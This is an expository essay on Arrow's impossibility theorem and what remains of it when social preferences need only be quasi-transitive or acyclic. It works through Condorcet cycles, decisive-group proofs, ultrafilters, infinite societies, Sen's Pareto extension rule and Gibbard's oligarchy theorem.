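# Arrow's Impossibility Theorem under Weaker Assumptions of Social Rationality

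## What Arrow required of individuals, of the rule and of society

Social choice theory studies how many people's preferences can be combined into a single ranking or decision for a group. The group may be an electorate choosing among candidates, a committee considering motions, or a society weighing distributions of income. The American economist Kenneth Arrow founded the modern subject in 1950 with a theorem published in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. The theorem concerns rules that produce a social ranking of three or more options from any combination of individual rankings. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only individuals' rankings of that pair, then there is a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become society's.

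The proof also requires society's ranking to be as coherent as that of an ideally rational individual. Since the late 1960s, theorists have gradually weakened this requirement and examined how much of the impossibility remains at each step.

### Profiles, relations and choices

Arrow began with a set of options and a finite number of individuals. Each individual compares the options by a relation R, where x R y means that the individual finds x at least as good as y. The individual strictly prefers x to y, written x P y, when x R y holds but y R x does not, and is indifferent between them, written x I y, when both hold.

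Arrow counted an individual as rational if R is complete and transitive. R is complete if, for any x and y, at least one of x R y and y R x holds. It is transitive if x R y and y R z together imply x R z. A relation with both properties is an ordering, a ranking from best to worst that allows ties. A profile consists of one ordering for each individual. Three options can be ordered in thirteen ways, six without ties and seven with them, so three people can present 13³ = 2,197 different profiles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out.

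A collective choice rule assigns a result for society to each profile. In Arrow's framework, the result is a social relation R, with P and I defined from it as before. (Saying that society "prefers" an option is technical usage and does not assume that groups have minds.) The result can also be a choice function, which picks a non-empty subset from each set of available options. Arrow pictured the community ordering all the options once and for all, then choosing the highest-ranked of those available, so that the relation determines the choice function. But a choice function need not come from any complete and transitive relation, as Blin (1976) notes in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*.

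In the *Introduction* to a handbook of the field, Suzumura (2002) counts 6³⁶ such rules, roughly 10²⁸, in the smallest interesting case, which has two people, three options and no ties allowed. That is too many to inspect one at a time. Arrow's innovation was to write down properties that a decent rule should have and ask which rules have them all.

### Majority voting and the Condorcet cycle

The obvious candidate is pairwise majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* define it as the rule under which x R y holds for society if at least as many people weakly prefer x to y as weakly prefer y to x. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found a problem with this rule that can arise with only three voters and three options.

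| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Under majority rule, transitivity would then require society to prefer A to C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is transitive.

The circle leaves society with no best option, because whichever option it picks, a majority prefers another. It also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If a committee votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, if C is held back, A beats B and then loses to C. Arrow thought he saw this pattern in the United States Congress of his day, which was considering proposals for no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid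 to both public and parochial schools.

### The theorem

Arrow asked whether some other rule does better. Four of his axioms, in the form that later became standard, restrict how society's preferences can depend on those of its members.

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile.
- The Pareto principle: if every individual strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
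- Pairwise independence: if every individual compares x and y in the same way in two profiles, then society compares x and y in the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: no individual is such that, for all x and y and at every profile, society strictly prefers x to y whenever that individual does.

Two more axioms apply to society's relation alone, which must be complete and transitive. Arrow built both into his definition of a "social welfare function", which is one reason readers can miss that they are assumptions.

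Arrow's theorem applies when there are at least three options and finitely many individuals. A collective choice rule must then have a dictator if it satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence, and if its social relation is complete and transitive at every profile.

The theorem requires at least three options and a finite number of individuals. With only two options, transitivity rules nothing out, and majority voting meets every axiom. The number of individuals must be finite because the proof shrinks a powerful group step by step until one person is left. This person is a dictator in Arrow's sense but need not settle everything, since other people's preferences may decide between options when the dictator is indifferent.

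Arrow's first version had two other conditions instead of the Pareto principle. The first was that raising an option in someone's ranking never hurts it in society's ranking. The second, non-imposition, was that society's preference between two options is never fixed regardless of what individuals prefer. Together with independence, these conditions imply the Pareto principle. By non-imposition, there is some profile at which society strictly prefers x to y. If x moves to the top of everyone's ranking, society still prefers x to y by the first condition. Everyone now prefers x to y, so by independence society must prefer x to y in every profile where everyone does.

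Majority voting satisfies the four linking axioms and completeness, and fails only transitivity. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) restate the theorem to say that any rule that satisfies the four linking axioms and always yields a complete relation yields an intransitive one at some profile. They also prove the stronger result that, at some profile, the relation contains a cycle through all the options. They use "cycle" in a weak sense, to mean a chain of "at least as good as" comparisons that returns to its start and contains at least one strict preference. In Condorcet's cycle every preference is strict, so society has no best option. A cycle with only one strict preference may still leave a best option, and attempts to escape Arrow's result by asking less of society start from this difference.

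### Two meanings of "independence of irrelevant alternatives"

Pairwise independence is Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", an older name that has caused much trouble, applied to pairs. Arrow illustrated it with an election in which one candidate dies after voters hand in complete rankings. He argued that the count should go ahead with the dead candidate's name struck from every list, and that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate.

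He added a numerical example. Three voters rank four candidates, who get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. This method is called the Borda count, after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. x wins with 10 points, and z gets 8. Without y, whom every voter ranks below x, the places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and x and z tie at 7.

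Both illustrations change the list of options while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas the axiom holds the options fixed and compares two profiles. Blin concludes that the dead candidate is "not the premise" of Arrow's condition, and suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would have been a more accurate name. *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem* (Man and Takayama, 2012) gives the two ideas separate names. Arrow's official condition is independence of infeasible alternatives, which requires that the choice from a set depend only on preferences over that set. His examples are about Arrow's Choice Axiom, which requires that if some of the options chosen from a large set remain available in a smaller one, exactly those are chosen from the smaller one.

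*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example, again with the Borda count, that actually violates the official independence condition. Let 45 per cent of voters rank x, z, y and 55 per cent rank y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x beats y by 245 to 210. The first group then moves z to the bottom, changing its ranking to x, y, z. Nobody has changed their mind about x and y, yet y now beats x by 255 to 245.

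The axiom does apply to the dead candidate if, as Maskin proposes, a candidate who does not run is treated as one whom every voter ranks last. When y moves to the bottom of each list in Arrow's four-candidate example, x and z tie at 10 points each, whereas x had led by 10 to 8. No voter has changed their view of x against z, so the result violates the axiom. But this depends on a convention about what absence means, and Arrow did not state one.

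Arrow himself drew the distinction a page after his example. He wrote that consistency when the available set varies and preferences stay fixed comes from the requirement that society have an ordering, while independence deals with a fixed set and changing preferences. This division seems right to me. If x ranks highest among five options in a social ordering, it also ranks highest among any three of the five that include it. So the dead-candidate principle is part of society's coherence, and anyone who weakens that coherence has to decide how much of the principle to keep, for instance whether a chosen option must stay chosen when the menu shrinks (contraction consistency).

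Opinions differ on whether a rule should obey the official axiom, pairwise independence. Blin defends it as a guard against manipulation, because voters would have a reason to misreport where they place z if the social preference between x and y could depend on it. Maskin finds it too strong. A voter who places z between x and y has probably revealed a wider gap between those two than a voter who places z below both, and the axiom forbids a rule from using that information. Most theorems about weaker social rationality still keep pairwise independence, because they are meant to show what role Arrow's stronger rationality assumption plays in his result.

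### Degrees of social coherence

Arrow originally required society to have an ordering so that social choices would reflect rational choice-making. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applies to groups a standard that belongs to individuals. In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave a different justification, that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path by which society reaches it. Neither argument shows that full transitivity is needed. There are several natural weaker conditions, and for a complete relation they can be ranked from strongest to weakest, each implying the next.

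| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Transitive | If x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Semiorder | An interval order in which, if x P y and y P z, then for every w either x P w or w P z |
| Interval order | If x P y and z P w, then x P w or z P y |
| Quasi-transitive | If x P y and y P z, then x P z |
| Acyclic | No chain of strict preferences, of any length, returns to its start |

Semiorders and interval orders describe a chooser who cannot see small differences. In a semiorder, each option has a score, and one option is strictly preferred to another only when the gap between their scores exceeds a fixed threshold. In an interval order, each option occupies an interval on the scale, and x P y means that all of x's interval lies above all of y's. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006) treat the entire family, including acyclic relations, as preference with a threshold. Semiorders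 matter in social choice theory because they lie between Arrow's orderings and quasi-transitivity, and *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, by Blair and Pollak, shows that there is still a dictator when social preferences need only be semiorders.

Majority voting can produce a relation that is quasi-transitive but not transitive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, one voter ranks the options C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. They disagree on A against B and on B against C, so society is indifferent on both pairs (A I B, B I C), but both prefer C to A (C P A). Strict preference is trivially transitive because it holds for only one pair. The full relation is not transitive, because A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, but A is not at least as good as C. A threshold explains the pattern if C scores 2, B scores 1 and A scores 0, and only gaps above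 1.5 count. Every quasi-transitive relation on three options is a semiorder, so the middle conditions differ only when there are at least four options. With x P y, z P w and indifference everywhere else, strict preference is transitive but the relation is not an interval order.

Adding a fourth voter who agrees with voter 1 to the Condorcet profile makes the majority relation acyclic but not quasi-transitive. A now beats B and B beats C, each by three to one, but A and C tie at two all. So A P B, B P C and A I C. Strict preference is not transitive, since it doesn't hold between A and C, but it has no cycle.

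Society can still choose in this last case, because A is at least as good as everything else. The point is general. Take any finite set of options and a complete, acyclic relation, and suppose that the set had no best option. Then for each option in it there would be another that society strictly prefers. Start anywhere and keep moving to something strictly better. The set is finite, so sooner or later the path comes back to an option it has already visited, and the stretch between the two visits is a circle of strict preference, which acyclicity rules out. Conversely, if some strict preferences do form a circle, the options on that circle make up a finite set with no best member. For a complete relation, then, acyclicity is exactly what it takes for every non-empty finite set to contain a best option. Anyone who wants society's relation only as a guide to choice has no use for more. (If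 society may leave some pairs unranked the argument changes, and Suzumura consistency, which bars any circle of "at least as good as" judgments that contains a strict preference, becomes the natural condition.)

### Treating people and options alike

Non-dictatorship is a very weak requirement of equality, since a rule that lets two people out of a million decide everything satisfies it. As the requirements on society weaken, many theorems use stronger axioms to exclude such rules, and three of these axioms recur.

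Anonymity requires that the social result stay the same if individuals swap preferences with one another. It rules out a dictator in any society of two or more, because the result would change if the dictator swapped rankings with someone with the opposite ranking. Neutrality requires that if the names of the options are permuted in everybody's ranking, the social relation changes by the same permutation. Positive responsiveness requires that if x rises relative to y in one individual's ranking, x does not fall relative to y in society's, and that if society had the two tied, x now ranks strictly above y.

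May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that, for two options, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms. Neutrality is more contentious when the options are whole states of society. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two transfers, one from rich Peter to poor Paul and the other from poor Peter to rich Paul. Paul favours both and Peter opposes both. Pairwise independence allows a rule to approve the first transfer and reject the second. If the rule must also be neutral, it has to treat them alike, because the pattern of preferences is the same.

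With three options, the three axioms can produce an impossibility without assuming transitivity. Suppose society's relation for the Condorcet profile is complete and acyclic. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, held by different individuals. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who holds which ranking, and by neutrality, the social relation must follow the renaming. So if society strictly prefers A to B, it also strictly prefers B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. A strict preference for B over A leads to the opposite cycle. Acyclicity rules out both, so society must be indifferent among all three options, as Holliday and Kelley (2021) observe in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*.

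Two voters against one produced only a tie in the Condorcet profile, so under pairwise independence a two-to-one split produces a tie in every profile. If one voter prefers x to y and two prefer y to x, then x and y tie. If one of the two then switches to x, positive responsiveness requires x to win outright, but x has only a two-to-one majority, which produces a tie. No rule for three voters and three options can therefore meet all these conditions.

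That argument shows that the axioms are inconsistent, but it doesn't produce a dictator. Arrow knew that the coherence required of society was the weak point. In a 1950 footnote he named rationality as the only one of his conditions for a satisfactory rule that seemed to him at all in dispute, and explained that he kept it because the consequences of dropping it were "so radical". But it can also be weakened in stages, from transitivity to quasi-transitivity, to acyclicity and further. The question is then what replaces the dictator at each stage.

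## How Arrow's proof uses transitivity

The standard proof of Arrow's theorem is about decisive groups. A group is decisive for x over y if society strictly prefers x to y whenever every member does, whatever anyone else prefers. It is decisive if this holds for every pair of options. By the Pareto principle, the whole society is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. In a finite society, repeating this step leads to a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator. The proof relies on the coherence of society's preferences twice, and needs much more of it the second time.

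### From one pair to every pair

If a group M is decisive for a single pair, x over y, then it is decisive for every pair. The economist Amartya Sen named this the field expansion lemma. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, prove it with six profiles, where z and w are any other options.

| M becomes decisive for | Members of M rank | Everyone else ranks | Society's strict preferences |
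|---|---|---|---|
| x over z | x, y, z | y above z | x P y (M), y P z (Pareto) |
| z over y | z, x, y | z above x | z P x (Pareto), x P y (M) |
| z over w | z, x, y, w | z above x, y above w | z P x (Pareto), x P y (M), y P w (Pareto) |
| z over x | z, y, x | y above x | z P y (already shown), y P x (Pareto) |
| y over z | y, x, z | y above x | y P x (Pareto), x P z (already shown) |
| y over x | y, z, x | anything | y P z and z P x (already shown) |

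In the first row, society prefers x to y because M does, and y to z because everyone does. If strict preference is transitive, society prefers x to z. People outside M may rank x and z in any way, so by pairwise independence society prefers x to z whenever M does. The other rows work the same way.

Every row combines only strict preferences, so quasi-transitivity is enough. Bossert and Suzumura show that the lemma does not need completeness either. Acyclicity is too weak, because in the first row it would stop society from preferring z to x but would still allow a tie. M would then gain only the power to block z.

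### From a decisive group to a smaller one

Let V be a decisive group with at least two members, split into two non-empty parts, V1 and V2, and let V3 be everyone else. Universal domain allows the following profile, which is Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of single voters.

| | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | z | y |
| Middle | y | x | z |
| Worst | z | y | x |

Everyone in V prefers x to y, so x P y. Only V1 prefers x to z. If society does as well, V1 has prevailed against everyone else. If society does not, completeness gives z R x. Transitivity then gives z P y, because z R x and x P y. Only V2 prefers z to y, so V2 has prevailed against everyone else.

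A group that prevails against unanimous opposition is not necessarily decisive, since a decisive group prevails whatever the others prefer. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits Arrow with the notion of a decisive group and Sen with the weaker notion of an "almost decisive" one. Suppose M is only almost decisive for x over y. In the first row of the earlier table, let everyone outside M put y above both x and z, and rank x and z in any order. Society again prefers x to y and y to z, and therefore x to z. M is thus fully decisive for x over z, and the field expansion lemma extends this to every pair. So either V1 or V2 is decisive.

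Arrow's proof uses full transitivity to infer z P y from z R x and x P y. If society strictly prefers z to x, transitivity of strict preference is enough. Full transitivity is needed when z and x are tied. It then gives z R y. If y R z also held, then y R z and z R x would give y R x, which contradicts x P y, so z P y.

This argument fails under quasi-transitivity, which allows society to prefer x to y while being indifferent between x and z and between y and z. Neither part of V then imposes its preference. For example, let V consist of persons 1 and 2, and let society strictly prefer one option to another exactly when both do, and be indifferent otherwise. This rule satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence, and its strict preferences are always transitive. Neither person is decisive alone, but the pair is decisive and each member is a vetoer, so the two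 form an oligarchy.

A textbook chapter, *Arrow's impossibility result*, uses the same profile but starts from y and z. If society does not prefer z to y, then y R z, and x P y and y R z together give x P z. This also combines a strict preference with a possible tie. The chapter adds that the proof does not need the preferences of V3, and leaves the check to the reader. The proof therefore works without the Condorcet pattern, though the pattern makes the conflict easy to see. To check this, suppose V1 is not decisive for x over z. Then there is a profile at which everyone in V1 prefers x to z and yet z R x. Keep everyone's ranking of x and z, and move y below x for V1, below both for V2, and anywhere for V3. Society prefers x to y because V does, and since z R x, it also prefers z to y. Only the members of V2 had to rank z above y, so V2 is decisive.

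The proof uses transitivity only for chains of social preferences in which at least one link is a preference that all members of some decisive group share. It therefore needs only that z R x implies z P y whenever a decisive group unanimously prefers x to y, and that the same holds with the links in the opposite order. A rule with a dictator can meet this condition and still produce an intransitive relation. Suppose person 1 is a dictator and, when 1 is indifferent, society strictly prefers one option to another only if persons 2 and 3 both do. If 1 is indifferent among A, B and C, and 2 and 3 have the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A from the earlier two-voter example, society's relation is again intransitive. Given the other axioms, transitivity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a dictator.

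### Decisive groups as an ultrafilter

Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, and Bengt Hansson (1976) proved that under Arrow's axioms, and with social orderings, the family of all decisive groups is an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a family of groups that includes the whole society and has the four properties below. Each property of decisive groups depends on a different amount of social rationality.

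| Property | What the proof requires of society |
|---|---|
| The empty group is not decisive | Society cannot strictly prefer x to y and y to x |
| Any group that contains a decisive group is decisive | Nothing |
| The common members of two decisive groups form a decisive group | Transitive strict preference |
| If a decisive group splits in two, one part is decisive | Completeness and full transitivity |

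For the third property, let M and M′ be decisive. Suppose their common members rank z above x and x above y, the other members of M rank z above x, and the other members of M′ rank x above y. Society then prefers z to x because M is decisive, and x to y because M′ is decisive, so by transitivity it prefers z to y. Only the common members need to prefer z to y, so they form a decisive group. Since the empty group is not decisive, any two decisive groups overlap.

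The contraction argument establishes the fourth property, the splitting property. Most definitions of an ultrafilter instead require that, for every group, either the group or its complement belongs to the family. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) starts from the splitting property and notes that the two definitions are equivalent. The splitting property immediately implies the usual condition, because the whole society is decisive and can be split into any group and its complement. A family that has the other properties but may lack the splitting property is a filter, and quasi-transitivity guarantees only a filter.

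Bossert and Suzumura report that Hansson also proved the converse. For any ultrafilter, there is a rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms, produces social orderings and has exactly that family of decisive groups. One such rule sets x R y when the people who find x at least as good as y form a group in the ultrafilter. The splitting property makes the relation complete, and the overlap property makes it transitive. *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* extends this correspondence between rationality and power by matching other rationality postulates for society with axioms about decisive groups, under universal domain and pairwise independence. It also gives an algorithm for computing the matching axiom for any postulate of a certain form.

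In a finite society, an ultrafilter of decisive groups always consists of exactly the groups that contain one particular person. We can find that person by splitting the society in two, keeping the decisive part, and repeating until one person remains. With n people, this takes at most n − 1 splits.

### Infinite societies

In an infinite society the splitting need never end. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that some rules for such a society satisfy all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Julian Blau apparently knew this in 1960 but never published his proof, according to *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*. No real electorate is infinite, but some models have infinite populations. Bossert and Suzumura mention social choice over an infinite horizon, where the individuals can be an endless series of generations.

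One such rule starts with individuals numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the family of groups that leave out only finitely many of them. The members common to any two of these groups form another group in the family, and adding members to a group keeps it in the family. Only the splitting property fails, since neither the even-numbered nor the odd-numbered individuals belong to the family. The family can be enlarged to an ultrafilter, which includes exactly one group from every such pair. No finite group is then decisive, because the group of everyone else is, so no individual is a dictator.

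The enlargement requires infinitely many decisions, which no formula specifies. Bossert and Suzumura point out that ultrafilters without a dictator cannot be defined explicitly and that proofs of their existence use non-constructive methods such as the axiom of choice. If the even-numbered individuals all prefer x to y and the odd-numbered all prefer y to x, one side must win, but the existence proof does not determine which, so in practice it is hardly better than having no rule.

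A second difficulty is that power can still be highly concentrated. If we divide the society into a thousand parts, or a million, repeated use of the splitting property shows that one of the parts is decisive. Suppose the individuals are the points of an interval and length measures the size of a group. Then for any positive share of the society, some decisive group is smaller. Repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the decisive half gives a sequence of decisive groups that close in on a single point, though an individual at that point need not be a dictator. Kirman and Sondermann wrote of "invisible dictators" for a related reason: when they represented such a rule in a different mathematical space, a dictator appeared.

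Bossert and Suzumura reply that this does not make the rule itself dictatorial. By Arrow's definition they are right, but the rule still treats individuals unequally. Suppose the even-numbered individuals are decisive and the odd-numbered individuals disagree with them. If individual 1 swaps rankings with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, the result changes even though the same rankings are present in the same numbers. The same argument works if the odd-numbered individuals are decisive, and one of the two groups must be. So no rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions can be anonymous in an infinite society if anonymity covers infinitely many swaps at once.

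In *Social Choice with Infinite Populations*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1997) constructed continuous rules for infinite populations that satisfy the Pareto principle and have no dictator, but are limits of dictatorial rules.

### Does transitivity do the same work in other proofs?

We can check whether the dependence on strict conclusions from ties is an accident of one method of proof by looking at proofs that organise the argument differently.

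Livson and Prokopenko, who present the theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, first prove that society is never indifferent between two options when every individual has a strict preference between them. Suppose instead that one group prefers y to x, everyone else prefers x to y, and society is indifferent. Consider two profiles in which the group ranks both y and z above x while everyone else ranks x above both. In the first, everyone prefers z to y, so society does too. Since society is indifferent between y and x, transitivity implies that it prefers z to x. In the second, everyone prefers y to z, and the same reasoning implies that society prefers x to z. But each individual ranks x and z the same way in both profiles, so this contradicts pairwise independence.

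Both inferences go from a tie and a strict preference to a strict preference, as in the contraction argument. A quasi-transitive society could avoid the contradiction by tying x and z in both profiles. Once ties are ruled out, the other steps need only conditions on strict preference. The final step supposes that a smallest group V that can prevail against everyone else has at least two members. In the Condorcet profile above, society prefers x to y because V does. Neither V1 nor V2 can prevail alone, and ties are impossible, so society also prefers y to z and z to x, which completes a strict cycle that even acyclicity forbids.

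The textbook chapter also presents a proof based on a pivotal voter, the first person whose change of ranking moves an option b to the top of society's ranking. Such proofs use the fact that if every individual ranks b either first or last, society must do so too. Suppose instead that society has a R b and b R c for some other options a and c. If everyone now moves c above a, nobody's comparison of b with a or c changes, because b is at one end of each ranking. Society still has a R b and b R c, so transitivity gives a R c, but the Pareto principle gives c P a. If society's two comparisons with b are ties, quasi-transitivity allows them to hold together with c P a, so this step of the proof fails.

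Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, instead assumes from the start that all rankings, including society's, are strict. A profile is dictatorial if society's ranking matches some individual's and nobody with a different ranking can change society's ranking alone. Bonifacio shows that, in a finite society, a rule has a dictator exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial. The second half of the proof turns any non-dictatorial profile into one that violates the Pareto principle.

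To illustrate the method with three options, suppose society ranks them x, y, z and no individual ranks them in that order. Each individual then disagrees with society about x and y or about y and z, since agreeing on both would give the same ranking. Bonifacio rearranges each individual's ranking so that z is above x, without changing either of these comparisons. For example, y, x, z becomes y, z, x, and x, z, y becomes z, x, y. By independence, society still prefers x to y and y to z, so by transitivity it must prefer x to z, although everyone now prefers z to x.

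This step involves only strict preferences. Ties matter earlier, when some individuals do share society's ranking and the proof has to change their rankings without changing society's. Bonifacio has them swap two neighbouring options. By independence, society either keeps its old ranking or makes the same swap, and Bonifacio then shows that for some pair it keeps the old ranking. If society could be indifferent, a tie between the two options would be a third possibility.

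The assumption of strict social rankings therefore plays the same role that transitivity plays in Livson and Prokopenko's first step. It also makes acyclicity, quasi-transitivity and transitivity equivalent for a complete relation. If society prefers x to y and y to z, acyclicity rules out z P x, and when ties are impossible, this leaves only x P z. The three conditions differ only when society may be indifferent.

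## When social indifference need not be transitive

Arrow's proof needs full transitivity only to infer a strict social preference when one of the comparisons is a tie. In 1969 Amartya Sen kept universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence, but required the social relation only to be complete and quasi-transitive. He found a rule that meets all these conditions and has no dictator.

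### The Pareto extension rule

One option is Pareto-superior to another if everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person strictly prefers it. Under Sen's Pareto extension rule, society strictly prefers x to y if x is Pareto-superior to y, and is indifferent between them if neither is Pareto-superior to the other.

Strict social preference is transitive. Suppose that x is Pareto-superior to y and y to z. Since individual rankings are transitive, everyone finds x at least as good as z. Someone strictly prefers x to y, and that person also strictly prefers x to z, so x is Pareto-superior to z. The rule uses only individuals' rankings of the two options in question, so it satisfies pairwise independence. It also satisfies the Pareto principle. In a society of two or more, nobody is a dictator, because one person with the opposite preference can produce a tie. The rule is also anonymous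 and neutral.

Its weakness is the number of ties it produces. Suppose three voters rank four options as follows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | D | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | D |
| Worst | D | B | B |

All three voters prefer A to B, so society does too. On each of the other five pairs at least one voter disagrees with the rest, so society is indifferent. C ties with both A and B even though A is better than B, which is the kind of intransitivity that Sen's condition permits. The rule eliminates only B, leaving A, C and D as the best options. Yet C beats every other option by two votes to one, so majority voting would have chosen it without any cycle at the top. The size of the majority makes no difference. If 999,999 people prefer C to A and one person prefers A to C, A and C still tie.

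Breaking ties pair by pair can bring back Condorcet's cycle. Suppose society settles each tied pair by a fixed list, B, C, A, D, in favour of whichever option comes earlier. In the example, B then beats C and C beats A, but A still beats B because the voters are unanimous. For a complete relation without ties between distinct options, quasi-transitivity and transitivity are the same condition, so Arrow's theorem applies again whenever a pair-by-pair tie-breaker always gives a strict verdict. Society could instead draw lots once among A, C and D, which avoids the cycle but leaves most of the decision to chance.

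### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

Sen's rule gives every individual a veto. Allan Gibbard showed that vetoes are unavoidable under Sen's conditions. He wrote up the result in 1969 but did not publish it until 2014, in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein were the first to publish a proof, in 1972.

The theorem applies when there are at least three options and finitely many individuals. If a rule satisfies universal domain, the Pareto principle and pairwise independence, and its social relation is always complete and quasi-transitive, the society has exactly one oligarchy. When all members of the oligarchy prefer x to y, society does too. When two members have opposite preferences over x and y, each vetoes the other's preference, so society is indifferent between them.

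Gibbard's *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014) presents the theorem as an answer to the philosopher Frederic Schick, who had proposed escaping Arrow's result by denying that rational social indifference is transitive. Gibbard considers the outcome as embarrassing as dictatorship and calls it a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let a single deputy block the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth.

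Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof that starts from a smallest decisive group. We present a simplified version. The whole society is decisive by the Pareto principle. Since the society is finite, we can remove members until we reach a decisive group G that would stop being decisive if we removed anyone else. It remains to show that each member of G is a vetoer.

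Suppose that person i in G prefers x to y, but society prefers y to x. Keep everyone's ranking of x and y, and rank a third option w as in the table.

| | Person i | Other members of G | Everyone outside G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of w | Between x and y | Below x and y | Above x and y |
| x against w | Prefers x | Prefer x | Prefer w |
| y against w | Prefers w | Prefer y | Prefer w |

Everyone in G prefers x to w, so society does too. By pairwise independence, society still prefers y to x, so by quasi-transitivity it prefers y to w. But only the members of G other than i prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. As the proof of Arrow's theorem showed, a group that prevails against unanimous opposition on one pair is decisive on all pairs. The other members of G would therefore be decisive without person i, which contradicts the choice of G. (If i is the only member of G, everyone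 prefers w to y, so the social preference for y over w violates the Pareto principle.) So society cannot prefer y to x, and person i has a veto.

There cannot be two oligarchies. If there were, someone would belong to one but not the other. Suppose this person prefers y to x while every member of the other oligarchy prefers x to y. Society would have to prefer x to y because the other oligarchy is decisive, but it could not because this person has a veto.

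No step of this proof depends on a tie or, as Weymark points out, on completeness. Completeness is needed only afterwards, to conclude that society is indifferent when two oligarchs disagree and veto each other's preferences. The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which supplies the decisive group that is then shrunk.

The theorem does not determine the social preference when members of the oligarchy are indifferent. For example, let persons 1 and 2 apply Sen's rule between themselves, and let society follow person 3 whenever both are indifferent. Strict social preference is still transitive, and person 3 has some influence. But when 1 and 2 have opposite preferences about a pair, no one else's preference about that pair can affect the social preference.

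In an infinite society the shrinking process need not end, and the oligarchy can disappear. Suppose society prefers x to y when all but finitely many people do, and is indifferent otherwise. If all but finitely many people prefer x to y, and all but finitely many prefer y to z, then all but finitely many prefer x to z, so strict social preference is transitive. No individual has a veto. Unlike the rules for infinite societies that satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, this rule can be defined explicitly and stays anonymous even if infinitely many people swap rankings at once. However, it declares a tie between two alternatives unless all but finitely many people agree on which is better.

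### Sharing power produces ties

In a finite society, an oligarchy can be as small as one person, who is then a dictator, or as large as the whole society. If the rule is anonymous, the oligarchy must be the whole society, because a rule that treats everyone alike cannot give a veto to some people and deny it to others.

Weymark uses this to re-prove a 1970 theorem of Sen's, which uses the strong Pareto principle in place of the Pareto principle. Under the strong Pareto principle, if everyone finds x at least as good as y, society must too, and if someone also strictly prefers x, society must strictly prefer it. The theorem is that Sen's Pareto extension rule is the only rule that always produces a complete, quasi-transitive relation and satisfies universal domain, pairwise independence, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle.

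The proof has three cases. If some people prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, two vetoes produce a tie. If some people prefer x and nobody prefers y, the strong Pareto principle makes x better. If everyone is indifferent, the same principle makes society indifferent. Sen's rule gives exactly these results, so no better anonymous rule could avoid its many ties.

The share of tied pairs rises quickly with the size of the oligarchy. Suppose an oligarchy has k members, and each is equally likely to prefer x to y or y to x, independently of the others. The pair is tied unless they all agree, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1). On average, an oligarchy of two leaves half of all pairs tied, one of three leaves three quarters, and one of ten leaves 511 out of 512. Real preferences are more alike than this assumes, but in a large electorate almost every contested issue has at least one dissenter.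 Weymark describes the result as a trade-off between equality of power and the share of pairs on which society is indifferent.

An oligarchy of everyone gives each voter a veto. Holliday and Kelley allow that such a rule may suit small committees that value unanimity and can achieve it, but consider it impractical where conflict is inevitable. This seems a fair limit on the objection, since partners in a small firm may want any one of them to be able to block a change, but a national electorate could rarely decide anything if every voter had a veto.

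Slightly relaxing the theorem's conditions does not remove the oligarchies either. A general theorem in *Classification aggregation* (2026) covers approximate versions of Gibbard's setting, although its error bound is far weaker than the one known for Arrow's theorem. Gibbard himself attributes the problem partly to the assumption that a single social preference relation must determine choices from every set of available options.

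### Requiring society to respond to voters

Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein also showed that positive responsiveness, one of the axioms in May's characterisation of majority voting, rules out every oligarchy of more than one person. If there are at least three voters, the conditions of Gibbard's theorem and positive responsiveness together imply that there is a dictator.

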